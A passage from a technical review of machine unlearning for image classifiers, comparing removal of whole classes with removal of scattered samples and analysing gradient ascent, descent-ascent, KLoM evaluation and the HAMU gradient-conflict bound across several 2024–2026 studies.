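| Li and colleagues | One person, Lacuna-10 | 0% (0%) | 5,000, CIFAR-10 | 97.0% (81.2%) |
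| Wang and colleagues | 500, CIFAR-100 | 0% (0%) | 100, CIFAR-10 | 88.8% (94.4%) |
| *Representation Unlearning* | 5,000, CIFAR-10 | 12.9% (0%) | 5,000, CIFAR-10 | Not reported |

The scattered result in *MeGU* cannot show much about forgetting. The original model classifies 94.03% of the 100 images correctly and the retrained model 94.40%, so unlearning had no accuracy gap to close. With so few images, the standard error is also more than two percentage points. Wang and colleagues' method lowers forget accuracy to 85.59% and the attack's score to 34%, compared with 74% for the retrained model. They count the low attack score as extra security, but judged by closeness to retraining, the original model does better on both measures.

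Fine-tuning in *MeGU* also damages utility, and does so more when removing a class than when removing scattered samples. Retain accuracy is 10.8 points below the retrained model's after the class "rocket" is removed and 4.6 points below it after scattered removal. The two tests use different datasets, but the results don't suggest that scattered removal does more damage.

*Representation Unlearning* uses forget sets of the same size for whole-class and scattered removal on CIFAR-10, but measures the results differently. For whole classes it reports forget accuracy and measures retain accuracy on test images. For scattered removal it replaces forget accuracy with a membership attack and measures retain accuracy on training images. Fine-tuning looks better on the scattered images, where the attack succeeds 54.4% of the time, almost the same as the 54.2% for retraining. On the removed class,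 the fine-tuned model still has 12.9% accuracy. These two results can't be compared directly because attack success and forget accuracy are on different scales.

The only forgetting-related measure common to both tables is the cross-entropy between the unlearned and retrained models' predictions on test images, where lower is closer. The study's own method reduces it from the original model's 1.97 to 0.36 for the class, and from 0.48 to 0.14 for the scattered images. The scattered images end with the lower score, but the method removes a larger share of the difference for the class (82%, compared with 71%). On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the share is larger for the scattered images, although the whole-class forget sets there are only half as large. Because the measure uses test images, it also reflects general behaviour more than behaviour on the forget set.

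He and colleagues include gradient ascent and SSD in their whole-class results but not in their scattered ones, because neither could forget the images and keep decent accuracy. As in the earlier account of SSD, they attribute this to the close match between the gradients of a random forget set and those of the retain set. The table of scattered results therefore omits two of the methods for which scattered removal was hardest.

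Whole-class removal is not always easy either. In Wang and colleagues' tests with a ResNet-18, SSD left a forget accuracy of 22% after removing one of CIFAR-100's 20 broad classes and 45% after removing another. In *Representation Unlearning*, NatMU left a forget accuracy of 35.6% after removing five CIFAR-100 classes, although it reached zero for single classes in He and colleagues' experiments.

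These objections apply least to the results of Khalil and colleagues and of He and colleagues. Each pair of experiments uses the same dataset, type of network and forget set size. In both papers, the methods match retraining less closely when they remove scattered images than when they remove a whole class. The difference is mainly in how much influence the removed images still have, since most methods keep their accuracy.

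### Whether methods that handle overlap gain most

If overlap between the forget set and the retain set causes the difficulty, methods designed to deal with that overlap should help most with scattered removal, and in absolute terms they do. CoUn's contrastive loss reduces fine-tuning's average gap by 0.40 points for scattered images and 0.03 for trucks. NatMU is essentially Amnesiac with blended images, and on He and colleagues' measures it improves on Amnesiac by 11.4 points for scattered images, 6.0 for "sea" and 1.0 for "rocket".

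But whole-class removal leaves little to improve, so almost any effective method would gain more on scattered images. The gains are not consistently larger on scattered images when measured as a share of the gap that the simpler method leaves. CoUn closes 62% of that gap for scattered images and about 75% for trucks, while NatMU closes 71% for scattered images, 81% for "sea" and 48% for "rocket".

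*Signal-Guided Optimization* seems to offer a more direct test, because Li and colleagues switch off the step that guides each forget image to a suitable new prediction. For scattered images, the step depends on the original model's confidence. If the model is confident about an image, the target is a mixture of its original prediction $p$ and an even spread over all $C$ classes,

$$p_{\text{target}} = \alpha\, p + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{C},$$

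where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. If the model is unsure, the target is the typical prediction for the nearest other class. With this step, forget accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 82.25%, close to the retrained model's 81.24%. Without it, forget accuracy is 99.46%. For a whole class, forget accuracy on test images is zero with or without guidance, and the guidance only raises accuracy on the remaining classes from 87.89% to 89.11%.

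The contrast is weaker evidence than it looks because the method's second step differs between the two cases. For scattered removal, this step only trains on retained images, while for whole-class removal it also applies gradient ascent to the forget set. Without the guidance, nothing acts directly on the scattered images, but gradient ascent still acts on the class. The scattered images also keep some influence after the full method. A strong membership attack on them still has an AUC of 0.749, meaning it ranks a forgotten image above an unseen one about three times in four.

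*Representation Unlearning* leaves the network's parameters unchanged and inserts a linear map between the last features and the classifier. Training pulls the features of forget images towards the average of the whole dataset and penalises any movement of retained features. A linear map sends neighbouring points to neighbouring points, so it cannot move a forget image far from a retained one with almost the same features. The CIFAR-10 results are consistent with this limitation. The map lowers accuracy on a removed class from 94.4% to 1.9%, but after scattered removal the attack's success falls only from 58.0% to 57.7%, compared with 54.2% for retraining. The limitation is not absolute, since on Tiny ImageNet the map closes 58% of the gap to retraining.

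*MeGU* also addresses overlap, but between classes. It uses a multimodal language model to identify which classes look alike and gives each forget image a related wrong label. It then adds noise patterns that suppress features of the old class and strengthen those of the new one. This makes sense when removing a whole class. In scattered removal, however, the model still needs the old class's features to classify its retained images, which may be why the method lowers forget accuracy too far.

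Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization*, study overlap in federated learning, where several clients train a shared model without pooling their data. They remove one of ten clients. When the images are divided evenly at random, that client holds about a tenth of every class, so removing it amounts to scattered removal. Wei and colleagues argue that unlearning should remove only what the model memorised from the departing client and keep whatever the other clients' data also supports.

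Their results suggest that averages like those in *CoUn* can hide large differences from the retrained model on some images. On CIFAR-100 with evenly divided data, the existing method FedOSD has an accuracy of 81.21% on the departing client's images, almost the same as the retrained model's 81.37%. On the 5% of those images whose classification depends most on their having been in the training data, FedOSD scores 54.0% and the retrained model 23.2%. Wei and colleagues' own method, which resets the parameters that matter least to the remaining clients and then fine-tunes, scores 30.8% on the same 5%.

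They vary how the data is divided among clients but do not compare removing a whole class with removing a client. Fine-tuning on the remaining clients alone generally fails on the most memorised images, but it is sufficient when the departing client's data has nothing in common with the rest. This is better evidence for the role of overlap than the gains of individual methods are, because the request is always to remove one client and only the relation between its data and the retained data changes.

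## What theory says about removing a random sample

A model retrained without a random sample of its training images should classify those images about as well as it classifies test images. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Ascent Fails to Forget* and use it to argue that gradient ascent is the wrong method for removing such samples.

Their Lemma 1 applies to a forget set $D_f$ chosen uniformly at random from the training data. Let $\text{Acc}_{\text{forget}}$ be the retrained model's accuracy on this set and $\text{Acc}_{\text{test}}$ its accuracy on the population from which the data come. Then, for any $\varepsilon > 0$,

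$$\Pr\big[\,|\text{Acc}_{\text{test}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{forget}}| \ge \varepsilon\,\big] \le 2\exp\!\left(-2\,|D_f|\,\varepsilon^2\right).$$

For 1,000 forget samples and a difference of five percentage points, the right-hand side is $2e^{-5}$, or about 1.3%.

The retrained model has never seen the forget samples, and random selection makes them typical of the population. The model therefore classifies each one correctly with probability $\text{Acc}_{\text{test}}$, independently of the others. The bound then follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how likely an average of independent bounded quantities is to stray far from its expected value. The bound is conservative. At an accuracy of 94%, the standard error for 1,000 images is about 0.75 points, so a five-point difference would be much rarer than the bound of 1.3%. For 100 images the bound is 1.2, which is uninformative because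 a probability cannot exceed 1.

Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt (2026) provide a numerical check in *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning*. They retrained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without a random 1%, 10% or 50% of a pool of 45,000 images, three times for each percentage.

| Images removed | Retrained model's forget accuracy | Retrained model's test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 450 | 94.22% | 94.34% |
| 4,500 | 94.28% | 93.81% |
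| 22,500 | 90.89% | 90.31% |

The two accuracies never differ by more than 0.6 points, even when half the data is gone.

The lemma does not cover whole-class removal, because the images of one class are not a random sample of the population. The retrained model scores zero on that class but well on the full test set, a difference that would be almost impossible if the lemma applied. The same proof works for removing a random half of the automobiles if test images of automobiles replace the full test set.

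Gradient ascent on a scattered set starts in the right direction, but forget accuracy only has to fall a few points to match the retrained model's. Pushing it well below test accuracy moves the model away from the retrained one. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also conclude that this inevitably harms test performance, but the lemma alone does not prove that. A large network could memorise wrong answers for 500 particular images and still classify new ones well. It would not have forgotten those images, however, because they could be identified from its unusual errors on them. A method that keeps lowering forget accuracy must either lower test accuracy too or treat the forget samples differently from unseen ones.

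### Ascent in a model with an exact solution

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues use "descent-ascent" for methods that combine ascent on the forget set with training on the retain set. They study a version that minimises the average retain loss minus the average forget loss, and they solve it exactly for a form of logistic regression, a linear classifier with one weight per feature. A sample with features $x$ and label $y = \pm 1$ has the loss $e^{-y\langle w, x\rangle}$, and a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ keeps the weights $w$ small.

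The first assumption is that the data fall into groups that share no features. Each group $j$ depends on a single weight $w_j$, and every sample in it has the same loss, $e^{-w_j}$. A large positive weight means that the model classifies the group correctly and confidently, while a weight of zero means that the model favors no class.

Let $p_j$, $r_j$ and $s_j$ be group $j$'s share of the full training set, the retain set and the forget set. At the minimum of each objective, the derivative is zero, which gives an equation of the form $w_j e^{w_j} = c/\lambda$. The Lambert W function solves such equations: $W(z)$ is the number for which $W(z)e^{W(z)} = z$. In terms of shares, Mavrothalassitis and colleagues' solutions become

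$$w_j^{\text{original}} = W\!\left(\frac{p_j}{\lambda}\right), \qquad w_j^{\text{retrained}} = W\!\left(\frac{r_j}{\lambda}\right), \qquad w_j^{\text{descent-ascent}} = W\!\left(\frac{r_j - s_j}{\lambda}\right).$$

A random forget set has roughly the same composition as the retain set, so the three shares are nearly equal. Retraining then changes almost nothing, but descent-ascent drives every weight towards $W(0) = 0$.

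As an example constructed for this report, suppose we have ten independent groups of 100 samples, with $\lambda = 0.1$. Each group has a tenth of the data, so each weight starts at $W(1) \approx 0.567$. The table compares two ways of removing 100 samples.

| Request | Weights | Original | Retrained | Descent-ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 samples from every group | All ten | 0.567 | 0.567 | 0 |
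| One whole group | The removed group's | 0.567 | 0 | Falls without limit |
| One whole group | The other nine | 0.567 | 0.606 | 0.606 |

When the removed samples are scattered across the groups, each group still makes up a tenth of the retain set, so the retrained model is identical to the original and the best response is to do nothing. Descent-ascent leaves the model unable to classify anything. Stopping early limits the damage but cannot improve the model, because even the first step is in the wrong direction.

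Removing a whole group should reduce its weight from 0.567 to 0. Gradient ascent lowers the weight, but will push it below 0 unless stopped, because no retained sample counteracts the decrease. The other nine groups have no samples in the forget set, so their weights reach exactly the values that retraining would give.

The size of the damage depends on how strongly the objective weights the forget set. Here the 100 forgotten samples together count as much as the 900 retained ones, so each forgotten sample counts nine times as much as a retained one. If every sample counted equally, the ten weights in the scattered case would fall to about 0.526 instead of 0, a much smaller error in the same direction. The damage also depends on the penalty. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the original and retrained weights are both about 3.39, while the descent-ascent weights are still 0. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues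 show that the distance between the descent-ascent and retrained weights grows without limit as $\lambda$ approaches zero.

The formulas also cover forget sets between these two extremes. If a group's share of the forget set is somewhat smaller than its share of the retain set, retraining raises its weight and descent-ascent lowers it. If its share of the forget set is larger, both lower the weight, but descent-ascent lowers it too much. In the ten-group example, the weight under descent-ascent falls without limit once the difference in shares exceeds $\lambda/e$, or about 3.7 percentage points. The outcome in this model therefore depends on how far the composition of the forget set differs from that of the retain set.

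The model leaves out two features of real networks. First, a real network does better on its own training images than on new ones. In the model, the samples in a group are interchangeable, so the ten that leave each group have no individual influence to remove. Second, deep networks have more than one minimum. The model has only one, so ordinary training on the retain set would reach the retrained solution for either request. *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024) points out that once a network fits its training data, further training on the retain set barely changes its predictions on the forget set, which is why many methods add gradient ascent on the forget set.

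Mavrothalassitis and colleagues relax the assumption of independent groups by giving retained samples the features $(1, \epsilon)$ and forgotten ones $(\epsilon, 1)$, so that $\epsilon$ sets the overlap. This version has no complete exact solution, but they use bounds and numerical calculations to identify a range of overlaps and forget-set sizes for which descent-ascent moves the model away from the retrained one.

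They also use a tiny non-linear classifier with two parameters to test whether later training on the retain set can repair the damage. Its 14 training samples sit at four positions along a line, with five negatives at −1, four positives at 1, one negative at 3 and four positives at 4. The best classifier gets 13 right and misclassifies the negative at 3. If two of the four positives at 4 are removed, retraining keeps the same decision boundary and gets 11 of the remaining 12 right. In descent-ascent, the two forgotten samples cancel the two retained ones at the same position, as if all four had been removed. The boundary then moves so that the negative at 3 is classified correctly but both retained positives at 4 are wrong, which leaves 10 of 12 right. This solution is also a local minimum of the retraining problem, so further training on the retain set cannot escape from it.

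### When one ascent step is enough

Ascent can also succeed provably. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025), in *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that a single ascent step of the right size closely approximates retraining if the training samples are nearly orthogonal, meaning that they have almost no features in common. The linear case shows why. A fully trained linear classifier is approximately a weighted sum of its training samples,

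$$w \approx \sum_i c_i\, y_i\, x_i,$$

where $c_i \ge 0$ is the contribution of sample $i$. An ascent step on sample $l$ subtracts a multiple of $y_l x_l$. If the step size makes that multiple equal to $c_l$, the step deletes the sample's term and leaves all the others intact. Since the remaining samples have almost nothing in common with the deleted one, their own coefficients hardly need to change.

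Melamed and colleagues extend the result to two-layer networks and to forget sets of several samples, each with its own step size. They also construct two-class data for which the unlearned network still classifies new samples well. The step size is critical, and in a test with ten samples in 1,000 dimensions, unlearning got worse as the step moved further from the correct size.

This does not contradict the ten-group example. If every sample is nearly orthogonal to the rest, removing one is like removing a whole group, so ascent moves in the right direction and only has to stop in time. But when a request covers CIFAR-10 samples scattered across classes, similar samples remain in the retain set, and the theorem's central assumption fails. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026), a paper on collateral forgetting, analyses ascent on a single point in linear regression and finds that the damage is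 localised.

A more general formula comes from Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*. They consider linear regression with $n$ training samples and a descent-ascent objective in which $\rho$ sets the strength of the ascent. For any set of inputs $a$, the difference between the predictions of the unlearned and retrained models is exactly

$$\frac{\rho}{n}\,K_{af}\left(I - \frac{\rho}{n}K_{ff}\right)^{-1} e_f,$$

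provided that $\rho$ is small enough for the objective to have a minimum. The vector $e_f$ contains the retrained model's errors on the forget set. The matrix $K_{ff}$ measures how distinctive the forget samples are and how much they overlap with one another, and it determines how far ascent amplifies those errors. The matrix $K_{af}$ determines how much of the result carries over to the inputs $a$.

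A retrained model makes few errors on scattered samples but gets an entire missing class wrong, so this formula suggests that removing a whole class should leave the unlearned model further from the retrained one. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern with a small network on 4,000 images from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. For descent-ascent, the average difference from the retrained model's raw class scores on the forget set was 0.010 for random sets and 0.038 for whole classes, and on retained images it was 0.009 and 0.031. The variation between runs was about as large as these averages, and the whole-class sets were larger, with roughly 350 to 490 images compared with 200 in the random sets. Size does not fully explain the difference, because the error vector was 4.6 times as long for whole classes, and doubling the number of similar errors would make it only about 1.4 times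 as long.

In the ten-group example, too, the largest departure from retraining is in the weight of the removed group. Overshooting there does not harm forget accuracy. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, descent-ascent reduced accuracy to zero on every removed class, as required. The request that ends further from retraining in raw scores can therefore be the easier one when measured by accuracy.

### Tests on neural networks

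Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also tested ascent on ResNet-9, a nine-layer image classifier, with CIFAR-10. They measured the results with KLoM, short for "KL divergence of margins", which Georgiev and colleagues introduced. The margin is a number that expresses how strongly a model favours the correct class of an image over the others. An image has a range of margins across repeated training runs. For an image $x$, KLoM compares two such distributions:

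$$\text{KLoM}(x) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{margins of retrained models on } x \;\|\; \text{margins of unlearned models on } x\big).$$

A KLoM score of zero means that the distributions match. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues used 100 unlearned and 100 retrained models for each comparison, and found that the margin distributions became stable only after about 80. They report the 95th percentile over the images in a set, because the average can be good even when a group of images is badly unlearned. KLoM also detects when a model has been reduced to random guessing. Such a model can pass a membership attack because it performs equally badly on forgotten and unseen images, but its margins are very different from a retrained model's.

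The study uses nine forget sets that Georgiev and colleagues designed. Three contain 10, 100 and 500 random images, respectively. The other six have the same sizes but are structured. To build them, Georgiev and colleagues estimated how much each training image affects the model's prediction on every other one, found the main patterns in these effects (their principal components), and chose the images furthest along the first or second component.

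Mavrothalassitis and colleagues tried 35 combinations of settings for gradient ascent and 48 for descent-ascent, and reported every result. Most runs left the model close to its starting point or broke it. On random images, some ascent runs brought the model's behavior on the forget set closer to that of a retrained model, but seriously damaged the rest of the model. On images from the first component, no run showed any sign of unlearning. Some descent-ascent runs succeeded on a set from the second component without breaking the model, but they used about a quarter of the computation that retraining needs to remove 0.2% of the data. SCRUB left the model close to the original throughout, as it did on scattered images in *MUBox*.

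So random images were not the hardest to remove. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues suggest that the first-component images all push the model in the directions that most affect its predictions, while the effects of random images spread over many weaker directions. They offer this as an intuition, and it resembles the partial cancellation of gradients that may explain why First-order has a weak effect on scattered images.

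Each structured set has at most 500 images, so at least 90% of every class stays in the retain set. The experiments show that ascent is unreliable for both random and structured subsets, but they do not compare removing scattered samples with removing a whole class. They also do not isolate overlap as the cause, because the structured images have unusually strong influence as well. The theory in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) supports a role for overlap, since it predicts that plain ascent stagnates or oscillates when forget and retain data are highly coherent. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) measures the conflict between forget and retain data by the dot product of their gradients.

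On MNIST, Mavrothalassitis and colleagues found that the original and retrained models were nearly indistinguishable on the forget images, even with 10% of the data removed, because so many digits are near-duplicates. An unlearning method can therefore appear to succeed on MNIST while barely changing the model. This may partly explain why Zhao and colleagues found small differences for random MNIST sets.

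### Knowing when to stop

Gradient ascent did seem to work on the set of ten random images, where some runs achieved low KLoM scores without breaking the model. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues call this an illusion, because finding such a run requires choosing the right learning rate and stopping at the right moment. They could identify the successful runs only by comparing them with 100 retrained models, which a developer would not have.

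Georgiev and colleagues call this difficulty the "missing targets" problem. The loss on a forgotten image should rise only to the value it would have under a retrained model, but that value is unknown and differs from image to image. When they tracked individual CIFAR-10 images during SCRUB, the losses reached their targets at different times. Many overshot while others were still rising toward their targets, so no single stopping time suits all the images.

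Lemma 1 partly solves the problem for a large random set, since a developer can estimate the right average accuracy from test images. If the request is small, the original model's test accuracy is a good substitute for the retrained model's. In Mirlach and colleagues' experiments, it was within half a point after 1% or 10% removal, but nearly four points too high after 50%. The average does not show which images the model should get wrong, and for a set of ten images, the lemma does not determine even the average precisely enough to be useful. When a whole class is removed, the target accuracy is zero, but it is still unknown which of the remaining classes the retrained model would assign to each image.

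Mirlach and colleagues based their method, ReGUn, on the idea that a model should respond to forgotten images as it does to unseen ones. For each batch of forget images, ReGUn takes a batch of held-out images with the same mix of classes and averages the original model's predictions on them. It then trains the model to give this average prediction on the forget images, while also training on retained images as usual.

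In a test that removed 4,500 random images, ReGUn lowered the AUC of a membership attack from 59.5% to 51.0%, close to the retrained model's 50.2%. Plain gradient ascent barely unlearned anything, leaving the AUC at 59.5% and forget accuracy at 99.83%. But ReGUn's test accuracy was 90.60%, about three points below the retrained model's. Its target, the average prediction over a batch, may be partly responsible. When a batch has equal numbers from all ten classes, that average gives each class roughly 10%, which is not how a retrained model would classify any particular image.

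Georgiev and colleagues instead supply a target for each image. They first showed that if a developer somehow had the retrained model's outputs, training the original model to match them would take less than 5% of the computation of retraining. Longer training would do little harm, because the model would settle at its targets instead of passing them. They then replaced the unavailable outputs with predictions. For an image $x$, the predicted output is

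$$f_x(\theta_o) - \sum_{i \in D_f} \beta_i(x),$$

where $f_x(\theta_o)$ is the original model's output and $\beta_i(x)$ is the estimated effect of training image $i$ on it. This worked nearly as well as using real retrained outputs, but estimating the effects is expensive. Their experiments on this cost used between 1,000 and 40,000 trained models, although the same estimates can serve many later requests.

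In one of their tests, the outcome of retraining was simpler to predict for random forget sets than for structured ones, which reverses the usual ranking. For random sets, they could ignore the effects of images on one another and keep only each image's effect on its own prediction, without making the predicted outputs less accurate. For structured sets, this shortcut made the predictions worse, because similar images reinforce one another and the effect of removing them together matters. Even so, ascent has trouble reaching the retrained outcome for random sets.

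### Methods that do not use ascent

Lemma 1 describes the retrained model, which is the target for every unlearning method, but the argument that unlearning does harm covers only methods that deliberately raise the loss on the forget set. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues exclude influence-function methods, which estimate how the parameters would change if the forget samples had been absent, and certified methods, which come with a proven guarantee. Their exact solutions also require nearly orthogonal groups and a very simple classifier, and they acknowledge that more complex models or methods might avoid the problem.

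In linear regression, the error can come from gradient ascent rather than from the removal request itself. Zhao and colleagues note that a Newton step, which uses the curvature of the retain loss to move directly to its minimum, reproduces the retrained model exactly for any forget set, scattered or not. In their MNIST network, where the step is only an approximation, it ended much further from the retrained model than descent-ascent did.

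*The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues, 2024) analyses a certified unlearning method. The method starts from the original model, trains it on the retain set until it is close to the minimum of the loss, and adds random noise to hide the remaining difference. If the loss has a single minimum, the method can remove a constant fraction of the training data at a fixed level of error, however many parameters the model has.

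Their guarantee applies to any subset of samples from the ordinary data distribution, even the worst possible choice, so it covers a whole class as well as a scattered set. The difficult case in this theory is data unlike anything in the retain set. Removing even one such sample can take longer than retraining, because the sample can pull the original model far from the solution that retraining would reach. Scattered samples from the ordinary distribution do not have this effect, and their resemblance to the retained data does not hinder a method that simply continues training on the retain set.

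## Experiments that vary the overlap between forgotten and retained data

If overlap with the retain set makes scattered removal hard, unlearning should get harder as the overlap grows, even when the number of removed images stays the same. *How Hard Can It Be?* tests this most directly. The researchers trained a ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and removed 5,000 images each time, changing the forget set step by step from a whole class to a random sample.

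A mixing ratio $\rho$ controls the make-up of the forget set. The researchers draw $(1-\rho) \times 5{,}000$ airplanes, then fill the rest of the set with random images from those left over, including the other airplanes. The table gives the approximate make-up at the five ratios they used.

| Mixing ratio | Airplanes removed | Other images removed | Airplanes that stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |
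| 0.25 | 3,780 | 1,220 | 1,220 |
| 0.5 | 2,630 | 2,370 | 2,370 |
| 0.75 | 1,540 | 3,460 | 3,460 |
| 1 | 500 | 4,500 | 4,500 |

Keeping the forget set the same size avoids the main weakness of the whole-class comparison in *MUBox*. But as the forget set spreads over more classes, more airplanes also stay in the retain set. No condition removes 2,500 airplanes and nothing else, so the experiment can show that overlap matters but not whether spreading the images over several classes has its own effect.

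The researchers compared their method, HAMU, with five others and judged each by the change in two losses. The forget loss should rise, and the retain loss should fall or stay the same. One version of HAMU, HAMU-Q, aims to raise the forget loss by at least a set amount at every step, and the other, HAMU-U, to lower the retain loss by at least a set amount.

When removing a whole class, HAMU and ordinary descent-ascent both forgot the class and preserved performance on the retained images within five passes through the data. At a ratio of 0.75, only HAMU noticeably improved one loss without worsening the other. At a ratio of 1, HAMU-Q damaged performance on the retained images and HAMU-U failed to forget. No method could separate the two losses, even after 25 passes, which took about as much computation as retraining.

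The HAMU comparison ran every method for only five passes with one small learning rate, which gave the other methods little time to work. Fine-tuning lowered the forget loss there even when the forget set was a whole class, but it forgot the truck class completely in Khalil and colleagues' longer, tuned runs. SCRUB also lowered the forget loss of the whole class after five passes, but was among the better methods after 25. The experiment covers only one target class and apparently one random seed.

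### The cost of a single unlearning step

HAMU comes from a calculation of how much retain loss a small unlearning step must cost. Let $g_f$ and $g_r$ be the average gradients of the loss on the forget set and the retain set. If a step changes the parameters by a small amount $\Delta w$, the forget loss changes by about $g_f \cdot \Delta w$ and the retain loss by about $g_r \cdot \Delta w$. The best step solves

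$$\min_{\Delta w}\ g_r \cdot \Delta w \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_f \cdot \Delta w \ge Q, \quad \lVert \Delta w \rVert \le R,$$

where $Q$ is the required rise in forget loss and $R$ limits the length of the step, so that the approximation stays accurate.

The answer depends on the dot product $\kappa = g_r \cdot g_f$, which is large and positive when the two gradients point the same way. Suppose first that we ignore the forget set. The best step then goes straight down the retain gradient and changes the retain loss by $-R\lVert g_r \rVert$. This step also raises the forget loss by at least $Q$ if

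$$\kappa \le \kappa_1 = -\frac{Q\,\lVert g_r \rVert}{R}.$$

In this easy case, the gradients are so opposed that ordinary training on the retain set does the forgetting as well.

If $\kappa$ is above $\kappa_1$, part of the step has to go towards forgetting. Moving a distance $Q/\lVert g_f \rVert$ along the forget gradient produces exactly the required rise. By Pythagoras' theorem, this leaves a length of $\sqrt{R^2 - Q^2/\lVert g_f \rVert^2}$ for movement at right angles to $g_f$, which does not affect the forget loss. The best use of that movement is to go against $g_{r\perp}$, the component of the retain gradient orthogonal to the forget gradient. The minimum change in retain loss is therefore

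$$F_r^* = \frac{\kappa\, Q}{\lVert g_f \rVert^2} - \lVert g_{r\perp} \rVert \sqrt{R^2 - \frac{Q^2}{\lVert g_f \rVert^2}}, \qquad \lVert g_{r\perp} \rVert = \sqrt{\lVert g_r \rVert^2 - \frac{\kappa^2}{\lVert g_f \rVert^2}}.$$

The first term is the effect of the forgetting movement on the retain loss, and the second is the improvement from the remaining movement. As $\kappa$ increases from zero, the first term grows and the second shrinks, because less of the retain gradient is orthogonal to the forget gradient.

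For example, let both gradients have length 1, with $R = 1$ and $Q = 0.5$. Then $\kappa$ is the cosine of the angle between them.

| $\kappa$ | Angle between gradients | Best possible change in retain loss |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 120° | −1 |
| 0 | 90° | −0.87 |
| 0.5 | 60° | −0.5 |
| 0.87 | 30° | 0 |
| 1 | 0° | +0.5 |

Beyond a second threshold,

$$\kappa_2 = \sqrt{\lVert g_r \rVert^2 \lVert g_f \rVert^2 - \frac{Q^2 \lVert g_r \rVert^2}{R^2}},$$

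every step that forgets enough also raises the retain loss. In the example, $\kappa_2$ is 0.87, so damage is unavoidable if the angle is less than 30°. HAMU estimates $\kappa$ at each step and is designed to stop when it passes this threshold, although the researchers switched the rule off in some experiments to show the hardest cases.

The threshold depends on how fast the developer wants the model to forget. If $Q$ is 0.1 instead of 0.5, damage is unavoidable only for angles below about 6°. The threshold also applies only to a single step, so it does not rule out reaching, over several steps, a model that has forgotten the data and performs well on the rest.

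### Why a random forget set is the extreme case

The average estimated $\kappa$ rose almost linearly with the mixing ratio, with a correlation of 0.994 under HAMU-Q and 0.986 under HAMU-U. These correlations come from only five ratios, so their exact values matter less than the steady rise.

At a ratio of 1, the forget set and the retain set are both random samples of the same training data, and the original model has trained equally on both. Their average gradients differ only by chance. If both equal $g$, a descent-ascent step with learning rate $\eta$ and weight $\alpha$ on the ascent is

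$$\Delta w = -\eta\,[(1-\alpha)\,g - \alpha\, g] = -\eta\,(1-2\alpha)\,g.$$

The model keeps training on the images it should forget when $\alpha$ is below one half, gets worse on both sets when $\alpha$ is above one half, and does not change when $\alpha$ is exactly one half. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* describes a similar cancellation when the two sets have closely aligned curvature. Such cancellation may also explain why descent-ascent changed both losses only slightly once the mixing ratio passed 0.25. To forget a random set without harming the rest, a method has to use information specific to individual images, which averaging over the whole set mostly removes.

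The value of $\kappa$ also depends on how well the original model has converged. If training had reached an exact minimum of the average loss, the gradients of all the images would sum to zero. With $n_f$ forget images and $n_r$ retained ones, this means

$$g_r = -\frac{n_f}{n_r}\, g_f,$$

so the gradients would be zero or point in opposite directions, and $\kappa$ could not be positive for any forget set. The damage that HAMU-Q caused at a ratio of 1 implies a positive $\kappa$. Either training had stopped short of a minimum, or unlearning had already moved the model away from one. Both are plausible. The researchers found that $\kappa$ increases as unlearning proceeds, and in a separate test the model classified at most 89% of the retained images correctly after HAMU-Q. Most of the networks in the earlier comparisons fit nearly all their training images.

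An undertrained model can still lower its retain loss through further training, which can offset the damage from forgetting, but a fully trained model has almost nothing left to gain on the retain set. The steady rise in $\kappa$ is therefore good evidence about this model, but the values may differ for a better-trained one.

### The target shrinks as the overlap grows

A more serious objection is that the HAMU experiment counts a higher forget loss as better forgetting. But a retrained model performs about as well on a random forget set as on test data, as Mavrothalassitis and colleagues proved for accuracy, so retraining barely raises the loss on that set. In *Loss is Not Behavior*, for example, the retrained model's forget loss on MNIST was about 4.4 for a whole class and 0.33 for a random set. A method that reached 4.4 in both cases would match retraining for the class, but its loss on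 the random set would be about 13 times that of the retrained model.

As the mixing ratio goes from 0 to 1, the ideal rise in forget loss therefore shrinks to the usual difference between training and test loss, which is small in an undertrained model. Every method raised the forget loss less as the ratio increased, but so would retraining. The comparison lacks a retrained model at each ratio, so we cannot tell how much of the decline is a failure to forget and how much is correct behaviour.

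Some difficulty would probably remain. Retraining leaves the loss on retained images low and the loss on forgotten images slightly higher, but at a ratio of 1 none of the methods could separate the two losses. The separation they needed was small, however, and HAMU-Q's fixed requirement pushes up the loss on forgotten images at every step, regardless of how much retraining would raise it.

A higher loss on the removed data does not guarantee that the model has forgotten it, even when that data is a whole class. In a test of batch sizes, HAMU-Q with batches of 2,048 images raised the forget loss by 0.48 and lowered the retain loss, which counts as success on both goals. The model still recognised 58.8% of the removed class, compared with the 0% expected from retraining. With batches of 256, it recognised 2.4%.

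Two models can also have nearly the same forget loss and behave very differently. In the MNIST experiments of *Loss is Not Behavior*, four methods ended with a forget loss between 4.37 and 4.40 when removing whole classes. On the forget set, the resulting models' raw class scores differed from the retrained model's by an average of 0.009 to 0.509, depending on the method.

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, found that a model can relearn forgotten data while its average forget loss stays steady. They first raised the forget loss, then trained the model on the retained samples most closely related to the forget set. To keep the model from relearning the forget set, they removed the part of each update that would change the average forget loss. Accuracy on the forget set still rose. The loss on forgotten samples similar to the retained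 ones fell back to almost zero, while the loss on the others increased, which kept the average constant. To prevent this, they preserve the whole distribution of forget losses instead of only its mean.

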